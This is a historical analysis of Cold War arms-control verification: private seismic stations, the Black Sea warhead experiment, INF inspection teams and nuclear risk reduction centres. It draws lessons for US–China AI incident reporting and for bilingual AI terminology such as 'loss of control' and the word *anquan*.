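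The administration let American seismologists go to Kazakhstan but made it hard for their Soviet partners to visit Nevada. In September 1986 NRDC invited five of them to help choose the American sites. Officials delayed the visas past the planned departure date. They then said the visitors could see the sites only if they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device that estimates an explosion's yield from the speed of its shock wave.

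The administration maintained that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 1974 limit, and it wanted both countries to accept CORRTEX before it ratified the treaty. The seismologists would have helped Washington make its case by attending. Moscow refused to send them, and they got seven days in California, where they chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported another official reason for keeping them out of Nevada, that they did not represent the Soviet government, although unofficial status had gained the Americans access to Kazakhstan.

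Velikhov tried to break the deadlock in February 1987 with a workshop in Moscow on measuring yields. He invited experts on CORRTEX and seismic methods from two American weapons laboratories, but they did not attend. NRDC did not open its permanent Nevada stations until April 1988. Cochran accused the administration of being afraid of scientific truth. He was a party to the dispute, but the visa condition is hard to justify on technical grounds, since the seismologists had no expertise in CORRTEX.

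Congress was more receptive. The seismologists gave supporters of a test ban their first recordings, which showed earthquakes but no nuclear tests, and Representative Edward Markey displayed one in the House. In 1986 the House voted to cut off funds for tests above one kiloton. In 1992 Congress passed an amendment that would end American testing by late 1996 if other countries had also stopped.

Von Hippel says that the stations had a "huge impact" on Congress, but the dates cast some doubt on this. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, an aide to Markey recalls starting work on a testing cut-off in early 1986, before the stations existed. The 1992 amendment passed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Probably the stations gave supporters of a ban a better answer to the objection that nobody could verify it, while much of the political pressure came from elsewhere.

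### A warhead on the Black Sea

The next project dealt with nuclear cruise missiles on ships, which had become a sticking point in the START negotiations. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to carry out experiments on verifying limits, but none followed. In April 1988, on a flight home from the Nevada stations, Cochran and Velikhov decided to run their own.

They wanted to know whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead on a ship. Soviet scientists disagreed about the detectors' range. One academician claimed that they worked at distances of kilometres, but calculations in a joint study under von Hippel and Sagdeev gave a range of tens of metres for an unshielded warhead. Before spending $70,000 on detectors, Cochran got Velikhov's assurance that he could use them on a real warhead. Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that Gorbachev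 had ordered the warhead's release over Khariton's strenuous objections.

On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta. The Soviet navy had removed all the ship's cruise missiles except one, in an exposed launcher above the deck. The American team of five physicists placed a detector with a germanium crystal about 70 centimetres from the centre of the missile's warhead. Each radioactive material in a warhead emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and this type of detector can measure those energies precisely enough to identify the material.

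Cochran had learned only the night before that they could record for at most ten minutes. A KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit, but Cochran and his colleague Steve Fetter added set-up and calibration periods and collected about 24 minutes of data. Soviet teams tried other instruments, with mixed success. Cochran's account covers seven experiments, of which these four differed most.

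| Detector | Team | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable germanium gamma-ray detector | NRDC | On the launcher | Identified uranium and plutonium |
| Neutron detectors on two helicopters | Kurchatov Institute | About 70 metres away | Detected plutonium |
| Gamma-ray detector on a truck | Institute of Physics of the Earth | On a ship alongside | Picked up the cruiser's steel but not the warhead |
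| Gamma-ray telescope on a truck | Vernadsky Institute | On shore | Failed to detect the warhead |

The helicopters, which came as a surprise, carried a Soviet navy system called "Sovietnik", according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009). Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute later told Cochran that it had helped to spy on American warships and could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one.

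Scientists from both countries compared results in Moscow two days later and in Washington that December. They agreed that the portable detector and the helicopters could identify a warhead of this type as the navy normally deployed it, but that shielding or a nearby nuclear reactor could hide one. The test conditions were favourable because the missile was unshielded and its location was known. Verifying a ban would be much harder because it would mean showing that no warhead was anywhere on board.

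The American team published its measurements in the journal *Science* in May 1990 and argued that a short reading at a few points would not reveal the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, and had some reason to. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory compared the published data with a library of American designs and identified the kind that fit best. Cochran thinks what they learned was harmless, but adds that Chinese scientists may have done the same. Detailed results from outside tests of AI models carry a similar risk.

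In November 1989 Cochran wrote to General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, that the Soviet Union seemed ready to store its ships' tactical nuclear weapons ashore if the United States did the same. Powell rejected the idea, partly because no effective verification existed. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush ordered such weapons off American surface ships, and Gorbachev followed within days. Neither leader waited for a treaty or joint verification, so the detector was evidently not the deciding factor.

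### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

*Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case for their influence. Its author, Evangelista, is a political scientist who had worked in Soviet party and academy archives. According to the favourable review in Abrams (2001), *The End of the Cold War*, he argues that networks of scientists, doctors and legislators supplied ideas that Soviet leaders then adopted. On this view, the 1985 moratorium came at least partly from outside the defence and foreign ministries. Many observers consider such influence negligible and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War, often arguing that his military spending pushed the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and forced Gorbachev to change course.

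Some evidence shows that ideas and facts reached the Soviet leadership. In February 1987 von Hippel and a colleague discussed missile defence with the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov in his Moscow flat, which the KGB had bugged. The head of the KGB sent Gorbachev a transcript, and someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages, mostly facts about the balance of forces. Von Hippel also took copies of the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, where an official exclaimed that the Defence Ministry never gave them such information. Even if the booklet exaggerated, an outsider could help a foreign ministry that lacked technical knowledge of its own country's weapons.

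It is much harder to show that the outsiders caused a Soviet decision. In October 1987 von Hippel and three West Europeans wrote to Gorbachev to propose deep cuts in tanks and other offensive arms in Europe. Gorbachev replied that their idea was very close to his own thinking, and in December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks. But Soviet analysts were already promoting the same approach, and one of them may have planted the idea of the letter. In the seismic project, too, Velikhov had suggested foreign monitoring before NRDC was involved. The scientists seem to have strengthened one side of an existing argument inside the Soviet government.

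Critics can also point out that Moscow controlled what the visitors saw. Soviet officers sealed the seismometers and limited the visitors' time beside the warhead. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting foreigners to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was.

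The visits did not always suit Moscow. In September 1987 Velikhov took Cochran, members of Congress and journalists to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that Washington said breached the missile defence treaty. The visitors took over 1,000 photographs. Soviet officials had already admitted internally that the radar broke the treaty, and the foreign minister said so publicly in 1989. Velikhov got his visit to Sary Shagan in July 1989, and von Hippel found the feared laser site "really pitiful". Hoffman concludes that the tours undermined both Soviet secrecy and American exaggerations.

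The order to the propaganda department confirms the charge that the visitors served Soviet publicity. Velikhov also used favourable coverage to help Gorbachev against opponents in the Politburo. The participants knew about the risk. In the Los Angeles Times article *Seismology Experts*, one of the seismologists says he strongly suspects that the Soviet Union has motives beyond science, but that he can still do valuable experiments. That is a fair answer about the measurements, because the host's motives do not change how an earthquake looks on a recording, but it does not address the choice of what to measure, which the Soviets partly controlled.

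Private parties face legal limits on their dealings with foreign governments, and they also cannot make commitments for a state. NRDC could not make Gorbachev extend his moratorium or Reagan join it. Physics Today reported in 1989 that supporters of such projects saw a more modest role for independent scientists, as "scouts" who explored technical ground before government experts occupied it.

In January 1988, eighteen months after the first private station opened, an official American delegation toured the Semipalatinsk test site under an accord between the two governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification*. The private stations may have made the visit easier to accept, but they did not determine its terms. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who took part in the private effort, now claim only a share of the credit. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped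 end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), they write that major policy changes generally need long struggles by coalitions.

### Why the group was useful

NRDC was useful to Velikhov because it was independent of the US government and could act quickly, with its own money and a chairman who could sign an agreement on the spot. It was weak in seismology, so it hired seismologists whose reputations did not depend on its politics. The seismologist who suspected Soviet motives also told the newspaper that he wanted to keep his distance from any political leanings NRDC might have. Sceptics found data from such scientists more credible than they would have found data from campaigners.

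Open publication also helped. In *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, Berger, Brune and other American and Soviet scientists jointly described the Kazakh stations, which they had built to the standards of a planned global network. Any seismologist could judge the work without trusting either government. On the American side, however, members of Congress used the work, while the administration mostly kept its distance.

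On the Soviet side, nearly everything went through Velikhov. He had known Gorbachev since their student days and was willing to act first and ask his permission afterwards. This gave NRDC access that no private group could have won by itself, but it also made the work depend on Velikhov's judgement. Impressed by NRDC's fundraising, he created an international foundation in Moscow, with Sakharov and several prominent Americans on its board. Within a few years, the American members resigned because Velikhov would not dismiss a manager they believed was corrupt.

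The journal *Science & Global Security*, which von Hippel and a Princeton colleague, Hal Feiveson, founded with Sagdeev in 1989, lasted much longer. It publishes technical work on arms control. At the start, its Soviet editors worried that their authorities would press them to print propaganda, so they asked the American editors to take a veto over any article from the Soviet side. They didn't want a veto themselves.

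## Inspection teams and nuclear risk reduction centres

The seismic stations in Kazakhstan depended heavily on Velikhov's access to Gorbachev. A treaty that runs for years needs staff who can do the work regardless of who has access to the leader. After Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, both governments had less than seven months to find such staff. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had to destroy 2,692 of them under inspection and notify each other before moving them to destruction sites.

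### An agency built in five months

Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February. A week later about 40 people, nearly all from the armed services, moved into an empty office at the Coast Guard's headquarters in Washington. Early estimates were for up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which republishes part of the agency's official history. Inspections began on 1 July.

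The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small body that advised on treaties, both asked for a larger role in the new agency. But ACDA had only 188 employees, while the Defense Department had 3.3 million and could reassign hundreds of them within weeks. The service chiefs also worried about Soviet inspectors walking around their bases. The White House put the new agency under the Defense Department and let the other bodies fill the deputies' posts, including one for counterintelligence from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). In a law on the agency, the U.S. Congress noted that most of its staff were members of the armed forces, whom the services trained and paid.

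A standard inspection team had ten members: a chief, a deputy, at least two linguists and about six specialists in fields such as missile operations. The linguists interpreted between the inspectors and their Soviet escorts and helped the chief write the official report in both languages.

The chiefs were experienced officers, most with at least 15 years' service and a good command of Russian. They were out of direct contact with Washington during an inspection, and Lajoie had no time to write detailed guidance for them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*, he interviewed each one personally and looked above all for "somebody whose judgment I could trust". The chief decided when an inspection began and ended, within the treaty's time limits, and signed the report before leaving the site.

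### The search for 68 Russian speakers

The agency asked for only 68 linguists, but when instructors tested 114 Russian linguists by telephone in January and February 1988, only 12 spoke well enough to meet its minimum, a level called "general professional proficiency". These figures come from McNaughton (1990), *Annual Command History*, the 1988 record of the Defense Language Institute, the military's language school in California. The request had looked easy to fill because the American services thought they had about 15,000 linguists across all languages, and more than 8,000 people had completed the institute's basic Russian course over the previous ten years.

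Most of the others had spent their careers in intelligence, where they listened to Russian or read it but rarely spoke it. Many were also too junior for the work. Fewer than half of the school's recent Russian graduates were still in uniform, and the services had no reliable record of where they were, so staff searched old class rosters by hand. The intelligence agencies didn't want to give up people they needed, and their security practices discouraged contact with Soviet citizens. The school's commandant called the result "an indictment of the first order".

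The school wrote a one-week course on the treaty's vocabulary in less than four weeks and began teaching it near Washington on 8 February. Forty-eight students took the first course, and 26 more took a two-week version a few weeks later. McNaughton thinks such a short refresher was only marginally useful, since the students' spoken Russian was rusty and nobody had yet taught them the technical side of their new jobs. A full six-month course did not start until March 1989, eight months after the first inspections. The school delayed some of its ordinary Russian courses and cancelled others to free up teachers.

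Rehearsals probably helped more than the lessons. From 7 April 1988, American teams practised at all 31 American sites that Soviet inspectors could visit. Those playing the Soviet side spoke Russian and made requests only through the escort team's chief and linguists. Two of Lajoie's colonels had recommended a delay because several team chiefs were unavailable, but he refused, since the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, later said it was in America's interest to make its mistakes before the treaty took effect.

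The linguists coped, partly because the treaty dealt with a short list of missiles, launchers and buildings, which made up for much of their lack of preparation. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who took part in 34 inspections in two years, told the agency's historian that she had been very worried about meeting unfamiliar terms, according to the Federation of American Scientists. There were fewer technical terms than she had expected. Interpreters in talks on AI cannot count on such a small and settled vocabulary.

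### Tape measures and a missile factory

American and Soviet officials tried to settle as many disputes as they could before the inspectors set off. In three week-long meetings between March and May 1988, they resolved more than a hundred practical questions, from how to refuel the inspectors' aircraft to whether an inspector could carry a torch and a compass. Some disagreements went to higher levels of government, and the Senate put off its final debate until the two governments had exchanged notes clarifying nine points about the treaty's meaning.

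The first American inspection shows how tightly the rules controlled each step. Sixteen hours before the team landed in Moscow on 1 July, Washington sent the team's arrival time and its members' names. The chief, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, waited at least four hours after arriving before naming the base he wanted to see, at Rechitsa in what is now Belarus. The Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get him there, which left little time to hide anything as large as a missile. After a briefing from the base commander, the team could spend 24 hours on the site, but it finished in about eight. Kelley and the chief escort signed two copies of a report listing what the inspectors had counted. The treaty required the report to be factual, so they did not have to agree on what the facts implied.

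Measurements were another way to avoid arguments. An American team went to six Soviet sites and measured a randomly chosen missile and launcher of each type. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles. Later inspectors used these figures as their standard, so they could often settle a dispute about a suspicious container by checking whether a banned missile would fit inside.

The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the plant had produced the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The SS-25's container was slightly larger, so an SS-20 might have left the factory inside one. The missiles' first stages looked alike, but their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live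 beside the plant for up to 13 years and watch the gate day and night. They could weigh, measure and scan railway wagons big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a container opened, but they could not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors had similar rights outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

Inspectors could not change the treaty or rule on what it meant. A joint commission in Geneva handled those questions, and it took until December 1989 to complete its detailed agreement on inspection procedures. By then the teams had carried out hundreds of inspections under provisional rules. AI evaluators might work the same way, running agreed tests on site and leaving disputes about the agreement to a separate body, but they would first need a measurement as uncontroversial as the length of a missile stage.

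In the first 60 days of inspections, American teams made 114 visits covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 visits. At times fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff were in Washington. The U.S. Congress found that the treaty was "already placing severe stress on current personnel resources" and called for a database of people with the technical or language skills for inspections. More treaties followed, and the agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

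### Two rooms that exchange forms

The notification of Kelley's arrival passed between two nuclear risk reduction centres that had opened only that spring. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace them to a working group that the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner began in the early 1980s. The group wanted centres where the two sides could also discuss nuclear doctrine and work together if terrorists got hold of a bomb. According to CIA reports from the negotiations, the American delegation proposed several roles, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. Some American commentators still blamed the Reagan administration later for narrowing the plan.

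The agreement of 15 September 1987 made the centres a channel for messages that other agreements required. The United States put its centre in the State Department, where it began work on 1 April 1988. The Soviet Union put its centre in the Defence Ministry, within the organisation that handled most of the inspections. Its head, General Vladimir Medvedev, thought this arrangement better for carrying out the treaty. It meant fewer handovers between offices, while the American arrangement kept diplomats involved in the daily exchange of messages.

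Notifications follow set formats, much like forms. An inspection notification gives the date and time of arrival, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the time when the team's chief will name the site. Others report that a country is about to move a missile or has destroyed one. The directors of the two centres met in Washington in April 1988 to work out the formats, and the two sides agreed on more than three dozen for the INF Treaty alone.

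Fixed formats reduce translation errors because negotiators have already agreed what each line means in both languages. The duty officer transfers a date, a place or a type of missile, and seldom needs to interpret a sentence. With a free-form letter, a translator might be unsure whether a missile "has left" its base or "is leaving" it. Fixed formats also save time inside a government. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notifications as essentially authorised in advance, so nobody has to ask a superior whether to send one.

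The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the American centre handles messages and their translation. The agency responsible for an agreement drafts the outgoing message, and the centre checks it and sends it within a set time, always in English, for the recipient to translate. When a foreign message arrives, the centre's watch officers translate it into English, starting with the most urgent, and pass it to the agencies that need it. This arrangement avoids disputes over the quality of American translations into Russian, but the sender cannot check the recipient's translation for errors.

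In 1988 the American centre had 17 staff, and every shift included communications specialists and Russian speakers. The State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* later listed six working languages: English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Each language requires a competent speaker on duty even at night and on public holidays, so adding one is expensive. TIME reported that the centre was experimenting with machine translation in case it could not staff any more languages. Machine translation would be safest for messages in fixed formats, which are the hardest to misunderstand.

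The American nuclear risk reduction centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By 2022 it was handling about 5,000 a year with partners in more than 50 countries. Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained the figures from the centre's director. Five agreements produced nearly all of the 2022 traffic.

| Agreement | Subject | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 891 | 1,182 |
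| Vienna Document | Armed forces and exercises in Europe | 1,561 | 36 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Tanks, artillery and aircraft | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and their destruction | 77 | 122 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space launches | 66 | 114 |

In 2013 the United States and Russia began to use the channel for cyber incidents as well. The American centre also exchanges cyber notifications with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. That arrangement was first used in 2020, over the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in widely used software. The centre recorded only 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, compared with almost 13,000 under New START. A treaty can require a state to report every missile it moves, but governments rarely want to announce their own cyber operations,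 and a victim may prefer not to reveal what it knows. A channel for AI incidents could be used just as rarely unless the parties agree which events they must report.

### After the suspension of New START

New START notifications continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and their number that year was close to earlier levels. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty. The United States voluntarily kept sending its own notifications until June, hoping to persuade Russia to return.

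The line itself stayed open, and the operators kept exchanging test messages several times a day. Both governments said they would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) still described round-the-clock work on missile launches, chemical weapons and cyber incidents in December 2024. New START expired in February 2026, ending the obligation that had generated about two-fifths of the American centre's traffic in 2022. The launch agreement does not depend on New START, so both centres still had a reason to remain staffed.

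It is harder to say whether the centres have prevented a crisis. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have made miscalculation less likely, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Gottemoeller also has a stake in the answer, since she negotiated the treaty that produced much of the centres' traffic.

The best example of the centres' value is from 11 September 2001. The United States had put its forces on higher alert, and the attack had cut the Pentagon's link to the Russian military. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the American centre to tell Moscow about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day, so Russia might not have misread the alert even without the message. Still, the centre gave Armitage a tested line with a trained person at the other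 end while the Pentagon's link was down.

In January 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who watched for incoming missiles. President Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcase he would use to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre would have passed the notice on. This is likely, because the centre belonged to the Defence Ministry and handled such messages every day.

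### The call that China declined

The United States and China have had a Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said the balloon was for spying, while China called it a weather balloon that had blown off course. The same day the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its Defence Ministry later said that by shooting down the balloon the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

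The equipment evidently worked, but the Americans had asked for a conversation between two ministers. By accepting, Wei would have shown that China was willing to talk about the incident on the day it lost the balloon. A watch officer at a nuclear centre makes no such concession by acknowledging a notification. The comparison slightly favours the centres, because most of their work is routine and nobody had set up a procedure for balloon incidents. But it suggests that duty staff should have standing permission to receive a message and say that they have passed it on, while their superiors decide whether to talk.

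China may find even that difficult. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe its government as unaccustomed to routine communications without constant supervision. A shift of interpreters and engineers would be of limited use if each reply had to wait for a senior official's approval. Practice could help, because officials who have seen thousands of harmless messages have less reason to treat the next one as a political test. The nuclear centres test their line with a human operator every two hours. Officials get far less experience from a telephone line that ministers use a few times a year, and every call on it attracts attention.

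China also needs a reason to answer a crisis line. In an August 2023 paper on nuclear risks, it argued that preventing crises should come before controlling them, and accused unnamed states of calling for lower risks while creating crises. On this view, a dependable crisis line mainly helps the United States, because it makes American patrols and surveillance near China less dangerous. American officials can reply that an accident would hurt both countries, but China could agree and still object to the patrols. The nuclear centres avoided much of this problem because each side received something it wanted from the other, such as advance notice of a missile launch.

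China already has similar exchanges with Russia. Agreements from 1996 and 1997 cover troops and exercises near China's borders with Russia and three Central Asian states, and provide for annual data exchanges and regular inspections. China and Russia also notify each other of missile launches. Beijing therefore has some experience of scheduled messages that both sides find useful. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after talks with Beijing in September 2026 could begin the same way, with regular test messages and a few harmless reports in an agreed format. Staff on both sides would then know each other's procedures before they had to report something serious.

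## Glossaries, interpreters and the Chinese word for safety

American and Chinese officials can exchange incident reports in a fixed format only if each line means the same thing in English and Chinese. Missile notifications met this condition from the start because treaty negotiators had already settled the terminology. But much AI vocabulary is only a few years old, and the usual Chinese word for "safety" also means "security".

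### Interpreters, translators and treaty texts

Interpreters work with speech and translators with writing. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker stops every few sentences so the interpreter can repeat them in the other language from notes. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks a few seconds behind the speaker, usually from a booth. Consecutive interpreting can make a meeting nearly twice as long, but it gives negotiators time to think. Translators can look up a term or ask an engineer about it, but interpreters have to know it already.

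Each delegation normally brings its own interpreter to translate its words into the other side's language. A government can brief its own interpreter in advance and trust that person with its secrets, and the other side's interpreter can object to a mistranslation. When President Nixon met Mao Zedong in Beijing in 1972, he relied on the Chinese side's interpreter, so no American in the room could check what Mao heard.

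Interpreters at AI talks need to know what the speakers mean, but not how to train a model. The Chinese term for an AI agent is *zhinengti*, roughly "intelligent body". A more ordinary word for an agent, *daili*, means someone who acts on another's behalf, so an interpreter who chose it could imply that a company had authorised whatever its system did. Large numbers are also easy to get wrong, because Chinese counts them in units of ten thousand and a hundred million. Seventy billion parameters become 700 *yi*, and a tired interpreter can be out by a factor of ten.

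When both language versions of a treaty are equally authentic, neither automatically prevails if they differ. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers presume that a term has the same meaning in each version. If the usual methods of interpretation cannot remove a difference, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. This rule helps once a dispute has begun, but it does not replace comparing the texts before signing.

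The United States and China have lived with such a difference since 1979. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the English text "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise" and is stronger than the verb in the Chinese version of their 1972 communiqué. When senators raised the matter, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher said that the United States regarded the English word as decisive. The ambiguity may have made the communiqué easier to accept in both capitals, but it would be dangerous in an incident report, which an official may have to act on within the hour.

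Few American diplomats can help with such work in Chinese. The State Department's Foreign Service Institute allows 88 weeks of full-time study, or 2,200 class hours, for an English speaker to reach professional proficiency in Mandarin, compared with about 30 weeks for Spanish. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officers who did not meet the language requirement held 23% of the overseas posts that had one, down from 31% in 2008. These figures are old and cover all languages, but they probably understate the problem for AI, since an officer can pass the Mandarin test without knowing the word for a model's training data.

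### Glossaries for nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

Negotiators can reduce the burden on interpreters by compiling a glossary beforehand. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published a two-way Chinese-English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The two groups had been meeting for about twenty years, so they knew which words caused trouble.

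The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty produced a smaller glossary in 2015, with China leading the work. It contains 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. Because governments produced it, diplomats can rely on its definitions more safely than on those of private experts. But all five governments had to accept each definition, a slow process that favours terms with little dispute over their meaning.

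Private experts took on a more contentious subject when the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University set out to define terms for conflict in cyberspace. They agreed on 20 definitions in 2011 and another 20 by 2014. American officials called the subject "cybersecurity", meaning mainly the protection of computers and networks, while Russian officials preferred "information security", which could also cover harmful content. Defining a cyberattack did not settle whether a critical news article was a security threat.

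Experts from Europe and the United States have also defined AI terms together, in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the public for comments, then added 13 terms and amended 24 in the second edition. They had the advantages of working in one language and having allied governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University had neither when they began an AI glossary, and they chose a different method.

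| Glossary | Authors | Size | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, 2008 | American and Chinese scientists | About 1,000 terms | Joint list in two languages |
| Cyber conflict, 2011–2014 | American and Russian private experts | 40 terms | Agreed definitions |
| Nuclear terms, 2015 | Five governments | 227 terms | Agreed definitions in four languages |
| AI in national security, 2024–2026 | Brookings and Tsinghua | 36 headings in the American half | Separate definitions from each side |

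### Two definitions for every AI term

The AI glossary grew out of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since 2019. In a Brookings transcript (2025), a participant says the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely the two teams could understand each other. The teams agreed on a list of terms, and each side then wrote its own definitions, although China Daily described the result as a "shared glossary".

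They published the first 26 terms in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025 they proposed 20 more, all about AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added one more term in January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) draws on government publications where it can, but according to its introduction, none of the definitions is official and government policy takes precedence over them.

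Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists the Chinese working group's 14 members. Two came from the National University of Defense Technology, two were retired senior colonels and one ran an institute of military law. The list includes no professional translator. The group relied on military encyclopaedias, national standards and Chinese government papers, so an American reader can use the findings to learn which documents a Chinese official is likely to consult.

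Separate definitions show disagreements that a joint text might hide. The American experts define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can still override it. The Chinese group cites its government's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that humans cannot predict. A weapon with an off switch could therefore be autonomous by the American definition but fall outside a Chinese ban. Two governments could both announce that they oppose autonomous weapons while agreeing on almost none of the weapons to prohibit.

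Sometimes the two halves of an entry describe different things. Under "intelligent cluster/swarm systems", the Americans describe groups of robots that coordinate their actions. The Chinese entry begins with a cluster of computing units under unified control, such as AI servers, and then turns to swarm intelligence. The Chinese word *jiqun* can mean either a cluster or a swarm, so an interpreter without the context could mistake a reference to a squadron of drones for one to a data centre.

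The Chinese group also notes where an English phrase has no settled Chinese equivalent. It considers "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, a scholars' concept and not an official military term. The American definition also comes from scholars, while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A diplomat who asks a Chinese officer to endorse "meaningful human control" is therefore using a phrase that is not an official military term in either country.

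The most useful term to compare for AI diplomacy is "loss of control". The American experts define it as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and list deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the military lawyer Li Qiang, applies the term when either the system does not work towards the goals people intended or humans "are unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation".

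Only the second Chinese alternative resembles the American definition. A delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address is out of control under the first, even if its operator can stop it at any time. Li also includes the danger that terrorists could use a model to learn to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse. If the two governments promised to report every loss of control, China's wording would cover far more events than America's.

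Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, so he borrowed from other fields, including international law. Courts have used two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means helping to organise or plan the group's military actions as well as supporting it, while "effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying both tests to AI systems by analogy. The choice between them would matter a great deal, because a company whose agent broke into a hospital's network without being told to would not meet the test of effective control, and might then argue that it was not responsible. But the analogy is weakest on responsibility, because a company designs and trains its agent, which no state does with a rebel army.

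A definition that seems technical can contain a political choice. The American experts define an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population or make at least half of global infrastructure or the livable environment immediately unusable. Many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. In an essay for Tsinghua CISS, Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese working group, describes the ability to define AI risks as a new form of power, because whoever turns a definition into "scientific consensus" shapes which technologies people restrict. Separate definitions reduce this danger because neither side has to give up its own, but they cannot be copied directly into an agreement.

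The dialogue's list also has gaps, since its 36 American headings include neither "incident" nor "AI agent". This is understandable because the teams began with weapons and military command, but the negotiators of the new channel for AI incidents will have to define both terms themselves.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese speakers use *anquan* (安全) for both "safety" and "security". In English, a safety engineer worries about a car whose brakes fail, while a security engineer worries about a thief or hacker who disables them. Chinese engineers understand the difference, but have to say which one they mean or leave it to context.

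The Chinese edition of the 2024 glossary, also from Tsinghua CISS, has *anquan* where the English edition requires autonomous weapons to be used "safely". The English edition also quotes another Chinese government passage that calls for such weapons to be "secure", which is probably a translation of *anquan* too. An American reader might think the Chinese government had two different requirements when it had one.

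Zhao (2026), who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, proposes a remedy in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"). He wants engineers and computer scientists to keep *anquan* for "safety" and translate "security" as *anbao* (安保), a word that Chinese speakers already use for protecting people and buildings. He begins with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and crime. The usual Chinese translation of the name did not change, because *anquan* is used for both words.

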